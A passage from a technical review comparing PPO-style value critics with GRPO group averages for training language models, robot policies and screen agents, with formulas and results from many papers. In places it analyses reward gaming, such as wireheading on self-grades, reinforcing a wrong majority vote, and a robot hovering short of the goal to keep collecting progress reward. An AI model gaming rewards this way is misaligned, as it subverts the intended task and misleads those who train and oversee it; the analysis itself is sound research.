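| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
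| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best version of PPO leads by 2.7 and 1.9 points at the two smallest batch sizes. Few people would train a language model with only four rollouts per update, and GRPO is at a particular disadvantage in that setting because its groups contain only two rollouts. If the policy answers a question correctly 15% of the time, roughly its starting average, both rollouts get the same reward about 75% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from them. At a more typical batch size of 256, PPO's lead is 0.8 points.

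The terminal results are more relevant to practice. PPO leads by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tie at 2,048. But each score comes from a single training run, and the reported errors reflect only variation across repeated tests of the finished model.

A critic adds computation to each update but can reduce the number of rollouts needed. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update did about as well as GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342. The PPO figure excludes the critic's initial training, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was shared by all the PPO runs. Counting all of that training toward a single run would bring PPO's total to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's. At a batch size of 2,048, however, GRPO matches PPO with 18 to 29% less computation.

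### The three reasons tested

The control tasks allow episode length to vary while the rest of the task stays the same. The next table shows the batch size at which GRPO starts to lead or PPO stops leading.

| Task | Heavy reliance ($\alpha = 0.1$) | Medium ($\alpha = 0.5$) | Light ($\alpha = 1.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
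| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Tie from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |
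| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal | – | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

A strong starting policy was neither necessary nor sufficient for doing without a critic. GRPO overtook PPO on the shorter control tasks, where the policies were small untrained networks. With Qwen3.5-4B, a capable pretrained model, PPO still led at the smaller batch sizes.

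Having a single reward at the end doesn't settle the matter either, since all these tasks had one and the critic's lead lasted longer as the episodes grew. Wei and colleagues give a reason. Suppose the final reward lies between 0 and 1, and let $C$ be an upper limit on the average squared length of the gradient term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for one action. These terms are uncorrelated, so their squared lengths add up over the $H$ steps, and the variance $V$ of a single rollout's gradient satisfies

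$$V \le C H.$$

A longer episode can therefore need a larger batch to average out the noise. (With a separate reward at every step, the corresponding limit grows as $H^3$, so a single final reward does help, only not enough.)

The best of the three reasons is that sampling takes little compute, but this is less true of longer tasks. A mathematics answer in these runs had at most 4,096 tokens. A terminal rollout could involve 64 rounds of commands, and generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time. GRPO also has to wait for the slowest rollout in each group, as Venkatraman and colleagues note, whereas a critic can work with one rollout per question.

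### Why larger batches favour the group average

Wei and colleagues explain the crossover by how closely each method's gradient points in the direction of the true one. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true gradient. It is 1 if the directions agree and lower if the critic's errors bias the gradient. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single rollout's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine is roughly

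$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch shrinks the noise term, but it can never lift the cosine above $c$. If PPO has the lower alignment and the lower noise scale, and the noise matters more in small batches, the two methods are level at a batch size of

$$B^* = \frac{\nu_G\, c_P^2 - \nu_P\, c_G^2}{c_G^2 - c_P^2},$$

where the subscript $P$ stands for PPO and $G$ for GRPO.

If the alignments are 0.8 for PPO and 1.0 for GRPO, and the noise scales are 100 and 1,000 respectively, the crossover comes at (0.64 × 1,000 − 1 × 100)/(1 − 0.64) = 540/0.36 = 1,500 rollouts.

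| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A better critic raises the crossover point considerably. With an alignment of 0.95 instead of 0.8, PPO would stay ahead up to about 8,200 rollouts. A noisier task also raises it, and multiplying both noise scales by ten makes the crossover ten times higher.

The formula was accurate in the control tasks, where Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient from about two million trajectories. Its predicted cosines had a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum. GRPO's noise scale on HalfCheetah rose from 144 for 5-step episodes to 4,032 for 200-step ones. PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 onwards, but its noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so the critic sometimes added bias without reducing noise. Nobody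 has repeated the full measurement on a language model, where the optimizer and slightly outdated rollouts weaken the relationship between a gradient's direction and the resulting progress.

In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size. Most of the critic's benefit in these tasks seems to come from subtracting a forecast specific to the current state, and little from using later forecasts in place of the outcome.

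### Reference answers as an input to the critic

The critics in these language-model experiments received information that label-free training could not provide. In mathematics, the critic received the reference answer and a written solution along with the policy's text. In the terminal tasks, it received the grading tests and the target state. These inputs don't bias the gradient because they are fixed before the policy writes anything.

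In mathematics, giving the critic the answer made little difference to the trained policies. Wei and colleagues trained a second critic without the answer and compared the two at $\alpha = 1.5$. At the last token, the critic with the answer explained 97% of the variance in the reward, and the critic without it explained 53%. Yet the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points on validation questions at any batch size from 16 to 4,096, and by at most 0.3 points on the five test sets. Both critics still learned from true rewards, and Wei and colleagues did not run this comparison on the terminal tasks or with heavier reliance on the critic.

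Venkatraman and colleagues found larger effects. Their largest improvement in training came from showing the critic the completed grid in Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn. Without the grid, the critic has to solve much of the puzzle to tell whether a move was good. On a task about predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, they gave the critic the other three rollouts in the group and their rewards. An ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, and the one with the extra input did better than both. Their other method, TETHER, mixes the group average with the critic's forecast and shifts the weight towards whichever predicts the reward better.

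A critic can read the other rollouts without a reference answer, so this approach seems suited to self-generated rewards. With a majority-vote reward, however, the baseline can bias the gradient. A rollout's own answer counts in the vote, so it can change the rewards the other rollouts get. If the critic sees those rewards, its baseline depends on the same tokens it is supposed to help credit. Giving the critic the other answers without their rewards would avoid this, as would recounting the vote for each rollout with its own answer left out.

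### Forecasts that stay flat

To credit the right step, a critic's forecast has to change at that step. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, tested this on mathematics problems by stopping responses at 19 points and letting the policy continue 128 to 256 times from each. The success rate of these continuations often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, but the critic's forecasts hardly changed, and some moved in the wrong direction. They call this value flattening.

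They trace it partly to the way critics learn. With a single final reward $R$, every token in a response has the same training target. Write $v_t$ for the forecast at token $t$ and $\bar{v}$ for the mean forecast over the response. The critic's loss, which is the average squared error over the tokens, then splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \text{Var}(v_t)$$

The second part is the variance of the forecasts within the response, so it penalizes any change in them. Suppose a policy misreads a chart's axis halfway through a response and gets a reward of 0. A critic that forecasts 0.75 before the mistake and 0.10 after it has a loss of 0.286. A critic that forecasts 0.425 throughout has a lower loss, 0.181, even though its forecast doesn't respond to the mistake.

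This can't be the full explanation, because the squared error, averaged over enough rollouts, is still lowest when the forecast equals the true chance of success at every token. The penalty should therefore matter only while data and training are limited. According to Li and colleagues, a second cause is that neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context and so produce nearly the same update many times.

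SP³O trains the critic at only three points in most responses, at 30, 60 and 90% of their length, and adds a fourth near the end of long ones. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven sets of mathematics problems from 37.6 with ordinary PPO to 45.6. The gain for the 8B model was 2.0 points.

The explanation does not fully account for why the remedy works. Three randomly placed points gave 36.6, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Random points limit the penalty just as much as fixed ones, and if they are drawn uniformly, the closest two are on average an eighth of the response apart, so they are hardly redundant. Fixed positions must therefore help for some other reason.

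### Choosing better targets for the critic

Critics also have a reputation for making training unstable. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) investigated the causes by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, on which any sound method should reach nearly full reward. Standard PPO collapsed. Clipping the absolute change in a token's probability, instead of the probability ratio, prevented the collapse at $\lambda = 1$, but the instability returned at $\lambda = 0.99$, where the critic's errors enter the advantages.

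Some of the trouble came from the critic's forecasts falling outside the possible range of rewards, such as a chance of success above 1. Limiting them to between 0 and 1 made training stable again. Another problem was that the critic's targets contained its own earlier forecasts. It soon matched these targets almost perfectly while the policy's training remained unstable, so a good fit was little evidence of accuracy. Training the critic on the final reward alone removed this circularity.

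Qi and colleagues also stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. As a policy nears its best, the true advantages shrink towards zero, and rescaling amplifies the remaining noise into full-sized updates. Their method, with all the changes and one response per problem, matched or beat a group average that used 16 responses per problem and the same total number of responses. Wei and colleagues' PPO rescales its advantages, so their results may understate how well a well-built critic can perform.

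*Start Classifying* (2026) trains a critic to predict a probability for each of 101 bins spanning the range of values, and uses the average of that distribution as the forecast. The training target is a small bell curve around the observed value instead of a single number. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on five sets of competition problems rose from 15.9 with an ordinary PPO critic to 18.7. A critic with only two bins, for success and failure, reached 15.5, and one with many bins but no bell-curve smoothing reached 14.9, so the smoothing seems to matter more than the switch to classification.

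The ordinary critic was too optimistic. On AIME 2024 problems, failed rollouts got an average advantage of −0.60 and successful ones only +0.23, so the critic had forecast an average 60% chance of success for the failures. The binned critic gave about −0.46 and +0.46. A perfectly calibrated critic would show this symmetry only if half the rollouts succeeded, though *Start Classifying* treats it as a good sign. A direct test of the forecasts is more convincing, because their mean squared error fell from 0.296 to 0.121 on partial solutions with less than an even chance of success.

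### Critics that reason before they forecast

An ordinary critic produces its forecast in one pass, without reasoning first. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) suspected that this limits accuracy, and found that such critics made errors of about the same size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their alternative, GenAC, is a language model that reads the problem and the partial solution, reasons in writing, and then rates the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its errors were smaller than those of ordinary critics at every size, and shrank as the model grew.

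This is self-assessment used for credit instead of reward. In the main experiment, the policy and the critic both started from Qwen3-8B-Base, so a copy of the model was grading the policy's unfinished work. What keeps the grades honest is the critic's own reward. For a forecast $\hat{v}$ and a final reward $r$, the critic earns

$$1 - (r - \hat{v})^2.$$

If a rollout fails, the critic receives a reward of 0.19 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.99 for a forecast of 0.1. Inflating grades therefore lowers the critic's reward, whereas it raised the model's reward in the wireheading experiments, where the reward was the model's grade for its own answer.

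Strong models do not necessarily predict a policy's success well. GPT-5, prompted as a critic, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8B critic. GPT-5 may well identify a partial solution as correct so far, but the forecast also depends on whether the particular policy can finish it. Including the policy's size and average success rate in the input reduced both critics' errors.

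GenAC improved the policy less than it improved forecasting. It averaged 51.9 on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 50.4 for PPO with a pretrained ordinary critic and 50.2 for GRPO. Nearly all of the difference comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 problems, although Shan and colleagues report that the difference persisted across repeated runs. Each training step took about 2.1 times as much compute as with ordinary PPO.

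The table compares the three improved critics with a group average and an ordinary critic. The tests differ between papers, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Improved critic | Policy | Group average | Ordinary critic | Improved critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: training at a few points | Qwen3-4B-Base | 39.3 | 37.6 | 45.6 |
| Li and colleagues: training at a few points | Qwen3-8B-Base | 47.9 | 48.5 | 50.5 |
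| *Start Classifying*: binned forecasts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Shan and colleagues: written reasoning | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

An ordinary critic does about as well as a group average in every row, which helps explain why so many developers stopped training one. The improved critics score 1.7 to 6.3 points higher. Each figure comes from the paper that introduced the critic, and nobody has yet compared the three with each other.

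### A critic trained on a bad reward

Shan and colleagues argue that a critic resists reward hacking better than a reward model that scores individual steps, because a baseline doesn't change what the policy is trained to maximize. This holds fully when $\lambda = 1$ or when the critic's predictions are exact. But although the critic adds no new target to exploit, it doesn't protect against a wrong reward, because it learns to predict whatever reward it gets.

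In the earlier bar-chart example, a majority vote rewards the four of eight rollouts that wrongly answered 40. Suppose that all four misread the axis, and that a critic has learned to predict the vote's reward perfectly. Its forecast is 0.5 until the policy reads the axis, then rises to 1 after a misreading or falls to 0 after a correct reading. At $\lambda = 0$, the misreading gets an advantage of +0.5, the correct reading gets −0.5, and the other tokens get nothing. Because the critic assigns the wrong signal specifically to the step that decides the answer, training with it reinforces the misreading more efficiently than training with a group average would.

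Like EvoLMM's moving average, a critic can reinforce a mistake that all the rollouts share, which GRPO would not do. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.9 for such a question, each rollout gets a final advantage of +0.1, and the advantage stays positive until the prediction matches the reward. The critic must also adjust to changes in the majority answer, which can shift as the policy does.

No experiment covered here trains a critic on a self-generated reward for long enough to show whether collapse comes sooner or later than with a group average. The relevant short runs are inconclusive. SR-MCR did worse with PPO than with its own training algorithm, while SRPO's reward for reflections, which relied on an answer key, improved results with both PPO and group averages.

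Training the critic on true answers would not fix the policy either if the policy's reward still came from votes. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic would be only a baseline, and the average gradient would still follow the votes. At lower values of $\lambda$, the critic's forecasts would start to steer the policy towards correct answers, but they would then act as a second reward and require the labels that the votes were meant to replace.

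## Critics and group averages for robots, computer screens and image generation

A group average needs several attempts from the same starting state, while a value critic can learn from a single attempt at each one. Repeating an attempt is easy when the task is a question about a chart, because the policy can answer again. But a robot that has knocked over a cup can't try again until someone sets the cup upright, and a program that has bought a train ticket on a live website can't easily undo the purchase.

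As in the earlier control study, mixing starting states in one group distorts the advantages. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time when the cup is close and 10% of the time when it is far away, and half the attempts in a group start from each position. The average reward is 0.5, so every success is 0.5 above the baseline. A critic given the first camera image could predict 0.9 and 0.1, so a success would have an advantage of 0.1 when the cup is close and 0.9 when it is far away.

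### PPO and GRPO on simulated robots

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built from a vision-language model. It takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs movements. Simulators can restore any starting state, so researchers can compare the two algorithms directly.

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that outputs its movements as tokens, to pick up objects and place them in containers. PPO consistently outperformed GRPO over two random seeds. They also included a version of GRPO in which all the attempts in a group started from the same state. They suspect that GRPO's advantages become unstable because each movement changes the scene, but they did not test this explanation separately.

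Three later comparisons report exact success rates. *RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, a variant that outputs several movements at once. *π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used π0 and π0.5, which generate movements by flow matching, a method related to diffusion. *D-VLA* (2026) also used π0.5. ManiSkill and LIBERO are collections of simulated tasks.

| Policy and tasks | Before | GRPO | PPO |
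|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill | 53.9 | 84.4 | 96.1 |
| OpenVLA, unfamiliar variations | 39.1 | 75.2 | 81.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ManiSkill | 28.1 | 94.1 | 97.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, unfamiliar variations | 18.3 | 60.6 | 77.1 |
| π0, LIBERO | 57.6 | 90.0 | 96.0 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 77.1 | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| π0.5, ManiSkill (*D-VLA*) | – | 78.7 | 86.3 |

PPO scores higher in every row, by 3.5 to 16.4 points. The papers are not fully independent evidence, because the first three share senior authors at Tsinghua University and two of those three use the same training software.

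*D-VLA*, from a different research group, compares three software systems for running the training. PPO's success rate was 14.8, 16.2 and 7.7 percentage points higher than GRPO's on the three systems. But GRPO's success rate ranged from 58.8% to 78.7% depending on the system, so the software mattered as much as the algorithm. All these rates were measured during training, not in a separate test. Both algorithms trained for 300 rounds, but GRPO got through 31 to 67% more simulated steps per second, so a comparison after equal time would favour PPO less.

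A critic isn't always necessary for high success. Zang and colleagues used GRPO alone to raise a single OpenVLA-OFT policy from 42% to about 98% success on 130 LIBERO tasks. On ManiSkill, however, OpenVLA's success collapsed after about 400 steps unless they discarded groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. This is a little surprising, since such groups have zero advantage. Discarding them may help by changing how the loss averages over the remaining attempts.

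### Are the longest tasks the ones that need a critic?

In the experiments with text models and simple control tasks, critics helped most when episodes were long and batches were small. The LIBERO results seem to fit the same pattern, because PPO's lead is largest on the Goal and Long task groups.

The table gives the settings for the PPO runs. The policies choose movements in chunks of 5, or 10 on the Long tasks, and execute each chunk before receiving a new observation, so an episode contains far fewer decisions than movements.

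| Tasks | Movements per episode | Decisions per episode | π0: GRPO | π0: PPO | π0.5: GRPO | π0.5: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 240 | 48 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.4 | 99.6 |
| Object | 240 or 320 | 48 or 64 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Goal | 320 | 64 | 83.2 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 98.8 |
| Long | 480 | 48 | 81.4 | 90.2 | 77.6 | 93.0 |

The Long tasks have twice as many movements as the Spatial tasks but the same number of decisions, and PPO assigns one advantage per decision here. A simpler explanation for the small gaps on Spatial and Object is that GRPO already succeeds almost every time. PPO fails 77% and 86% less often than GRPO on Goal, but only 47% and 69% less often on Long.

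Chen and colleagues collected 512 episodes per round of training (64 simulated robots, eight times each). Critics also did well in this range on the longer control tasks, so the robot results are compatible with the earlier pattern. They don't confirm it, because none of these comparisons changes the batch size or the episode length while keeping the task the same.

### What the critic costs a robot policy

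To save training time and memory, these methods attach a small critic network to the policy, and the two share most of their weights. When Liu and colleagues gave the critic its own copy of the language model, the rewards were similar, but training was 35% slower and needed 81 GB of memory instead of 44 GB.

A critic for chunks of movements can make one forecast per chunk or a separate forecast for each movement. Zang and colleagues found that separate forecasts gave higher success on both ManiSkill and a LIBERO task group. This fits the idea that a critic is worth using because it divides credit more finely. Chen and colleagues still beat GRPO with one forecast per chunk, so the finer division isn't essential.

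The critic also has to learn before it can help. On ManiSkill, Chen and colleagues found that their policies got worse before they improved. They attribute this to misleading forecasts from a critic that had barely begun training. In a simulator, the dip uses some computing time, but on a real robot it would mean more failed attempts and perhaps broken objects.

### Agents that operate screens

Screen agents face similar problems because they act over many turns and see a new screenshot after each one. *PIVOT* (2026) points out that GRPO's uniform credit is also a problem for them, since a single wrong click can make the whole task impossible.

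A group average at each turn would solve this, but it requires several continuations from every turn. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) notes that the number of rollouts then grows exponentially with the number of turns. With eight continuations at each of five turns, one task would need 8⁵ = 32,768 complete rollouts. A critic avoids this branching by learning from other attempts what usually happens next. *Turn-PPO* (2025) brings back the critic for this purpose and has it make one forecast per turn, although its experiments use only text.

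The direct evidence discussed so far for agents of this kind comes from the comparison on terminal tasks, where PPO led at the smaller batch sizes. Those agents read text rather than screenshots. A critic might be more useful with screenshots, because it could learn to recognize an error message, or less useful, if it misses the same small details as the policy.

### Denoising steps and image tokens

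A flow or diffusion model starts from noise $x_0$ and refines it in $K$ steps into a finished output $x_K$. Flow models normally take these steps deterministically, which leaves no step probabilities for PPO or GRPO to adjust. Chen and colleagues therefore add noise during the refinement. In the simplest version, every step is random, and the log-probability of the whole chain, given the input $c$, is

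$$\log p(x_0) + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \log \mathcal{N}\big(x_{k+1};\; \mu_\theta(x_k, c),\; \sigma_k^2 I\big),$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the model's next refinement and $\sigma_k$ sets the amount of noise. One of their methods takes its noise from Flow-GRPO, which brought group averages to flow models.

Treating each refinement as an action lengthens an episode of 48 decisions, with four refinements each, to 192 steps. Adding noise to only one randomly chosen refinement per decision shortened the episode and made training twice as fast, with about the same final success.

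The critic in these experiments gives the same forecast for all the refinements of one decision. For π0.5 it takes only the camera images and the instruction as input, and for π0 it averages its forecasts over the refinements. PPO's lead on LIBERO must therefore come mostly from dividing credit among the decisions in an episode.

This limits how far the robot results apply to image generation. A generator that produces one image per prompt makes only one such decision. A critic of the same design would see only the prompt and predict its average reward, which a group average can measure from several images generated for that prompt. Repeating a prompt is also easier than returning a cup to the same position on a table.

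To improve on a group average, the critic would have to judge unfinished pictures. If the prompt asks for two red cups, its forecast of the reward should fall when a third cup begins to appear. In a generator that produces image tokens one at a time, this is much like forecasting from a partial text. In a diffusion model, the early stages are mostly noise, so a useful forecast may only be possible once the layout has formed. The robot comparisons can't show whether such a critic would be worth the extra computation, so it needs to be tested on image generators.

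### Judges that watch a robot work

All the comparisons between PPO and GRPO on robots used rewards from the simulator, which tracks the position of every object. Such rewards can be enough to improve a model's performance on a real robot. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes PEAR, which trained a 27-billion-parameter model entirely in simulation, with rewards only for task success. The model then succeeded in 60% of trials on a real two-armed robot that it had never trained on, while the original model succeeded in none. But training on a real robot requires another way to determine success.

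Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained three reward models from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. One estimates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, one classifies the task as complete or incomplete, and one selects which of two camera images is closer to the goal. PPO trains a separate value critic to predict the chosen model's reward.

The training labels come from 24 collections of videos. An image 30% of the way through a successful video gets a progress label of 0.3. These labels need no human scoring, but they measure progress by elapsed time, so they keep rising even when a robot pauses.

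The progress judge is not very accurate by this measure. Its average error is 0.302, compared with 0.378 for the untrained model. If the eleven labels are equally common, as they are in the training data, always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.273. The judge is better at ranking. On attempts the policy made before reinforcement learning, its ordering of images matched the simulator's about 80% of the time, and a policy can learn from a good ranking even if the scores are inaccurate.

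The next table shows the success of π0.5 on held-out ManiSkill tasks after PPO training with each reward.

| Reward | Untrained judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| Completion | 57.6 | 57.0 |
| Better of two images | 53.3 | 56.6 |
| All three added together | – | 55.3 |

The policy started at 55.6% and reached 60.7% with the simulator's own reward. The progress judge produced about two thirds of that gain, while two of three earlier progress judges left the policy below its starting point. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, and repeated tests of the same policy varied by one to three points. The improvement from training the progress judge is fairly convincing, but most of the other differences are too small to rank the rewards.

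Rewarding the level of progress at every step could also encourage a robot to avoid finishing the task. If success ends the episode, a robot that holds the object just above the bowl keeps receiving 0.9 per step, while one that lets go receives no further reward. Rewarding increases in progress would remove that incentive.

Wu and colleagues used the progress judge more cautiously on real robots. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them, and trained the policy to imitate the better ones, without PPO or a critic.

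| Task | Before | Untrained judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38.3 | 45.0 | 56.7 |
| Can onto cube | 43.3 | 31.7 | 55.0 |
| Open a drawer | 46.7 | 18.3 | 61.7 |
| Tissue out of a box | 8.3 | 95.0 | 88.3 |

The differences are much larger here. The untrained judge did best on the tissue task but made the drawer policy much worse, so success on one task is weak evidence that a judge is safe to use on another. Neither judge was the policy itself, so these results don't show how well π0.5 would have scored its own attempts.

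### A robot's own estimate of progress

Ghasemipour (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, does let a robot model supply its own reward. During imitation training, the model also learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. If $d(s)$ is that prediction in state $s$, a natural reward for one step is the fall in the prediction:

$$r_t = d(s_t) - d(s_{t+1})$$

Robots can also use the same prediction to detect success, so a group of them can practise with little supervision. Ghasemipour found that adding this practice to imitation learning used data more efficiently than collecting more demonstrations, and led to higher success rates.

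This reward closely resembles a value critic's signal. If $V(s) = -d(s)$, it equals the change in the critic's forecast from one step to the next. But a critic also learns from an outside reward, so a failed attempt lowers its forecast. When the forecast is itself the reward, a failed attempt does not correct it unless someone checks the outcome.

Over a whole attempt, the rewards add up to $d(s_0) - d(s_T)$, so moving back and forth adds nothing to the total, but a final scene that only looks finished can still receive almost the full reward. If the model predicts 40 remaining steps at the start and 2 when the robot holds the wrong cup over the right shelf, the total reward is 38. The success detector would probably miss the mistake too, because it relies on the same prediction.

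Separate progress judges make this kind of error. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, found that several of them credited a robot with progress while it handled the wrong object, even in simple scenes. To address this, they had a vision-language model write a timeline of events, then check and revise it before scoring progress. This suppressed more of the errors and produced better policies in simulation.

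*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a single model that alternates between outputting rewards and movements. Despite the word "Critic" in its name, the part that scores progress is a judge in the sense used here. Its training includes many mismatched instructions and examples in which the robot stalls or undoes its work, and people guide some of the early exploration. Both precautions make sense because the model would otherwise have to detect its own failures.

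How a method measures similarity to success also matters. *SRPO: Self-Referential Policy Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the reflection method of the same name) scores failed attempts by comparing them with the policy's own successful ones. Comparing pixels made the reward sensitive to changes in appearance. Features from ImageBind, a general-purpose encoder, sped up learning at first, but the success rate then stalled at about 85%. Features that capture how a scene develops gave steadier estimates and better policies.

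### A judge for single clicks

When an agent operates a computer screen, a judge can check an action before the agent carries it out. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as such a judge on about 160,000 correct actions and 150,000 artificial mistakes, such as typing before selecting a text field or stopping too early. The judge writes a reason and then answers yes or no.

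After fine-tuning on these examples, the judge trained with GRPO and the reward

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{consistency}}.$$

The consistency reward is 1 if the reason supports the verdict. A program checks this by counting approving words such as "valid" and disapproving ones such as "incorrect", and a language model settles ties. Agreement between reason and verdict rose from 90.5% to 99.6%, but accuracy fell from 66.1% to 65.3%, a difference of about six of the 738 test actions. Agreement was measured with the same word count used for the training reward, so some of the rise may reflect more predictable wording.

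Consistency can still matter despite its small weight. If all 16 rollouts give the same wrong verdict in the right format, training favours reasons that support that verdict, much as ACRE could reward repeating a wrong answer.

The final judge was right about 68.0% of actions, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model and 68.2% for GPT-5. Models trained to operate screens were poor judges. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 57.5%, and two versions of ScaleCUA scored 45.9% and 51.0%. These scores raise doubts about self-assessment, but the actions came from another model, so the test did not measure how well these agents judge their own work. A later agent, UI-TARS-2, judges whether it has completed web tasks during reinforcement learning. This may be easier than judging a single click when the final page shows the result.

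Wu and colleagues used their judge to check an agent's actions and to filter training data, but not as a reward for training an agent. When the judge checked UI-TARS-1.5-7B's actions and the agent retried after a rejection, success on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, rose from 29.2% to 31.0%. Using GPT-4o as the judge tended to make the agent worse. The judge also filtered 10,000 recorded actions for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Success on the phone tasks of AndroidWorld was 15.5% with the filtered data and 12.1% with all the data, a difference of four tasks out of 116.
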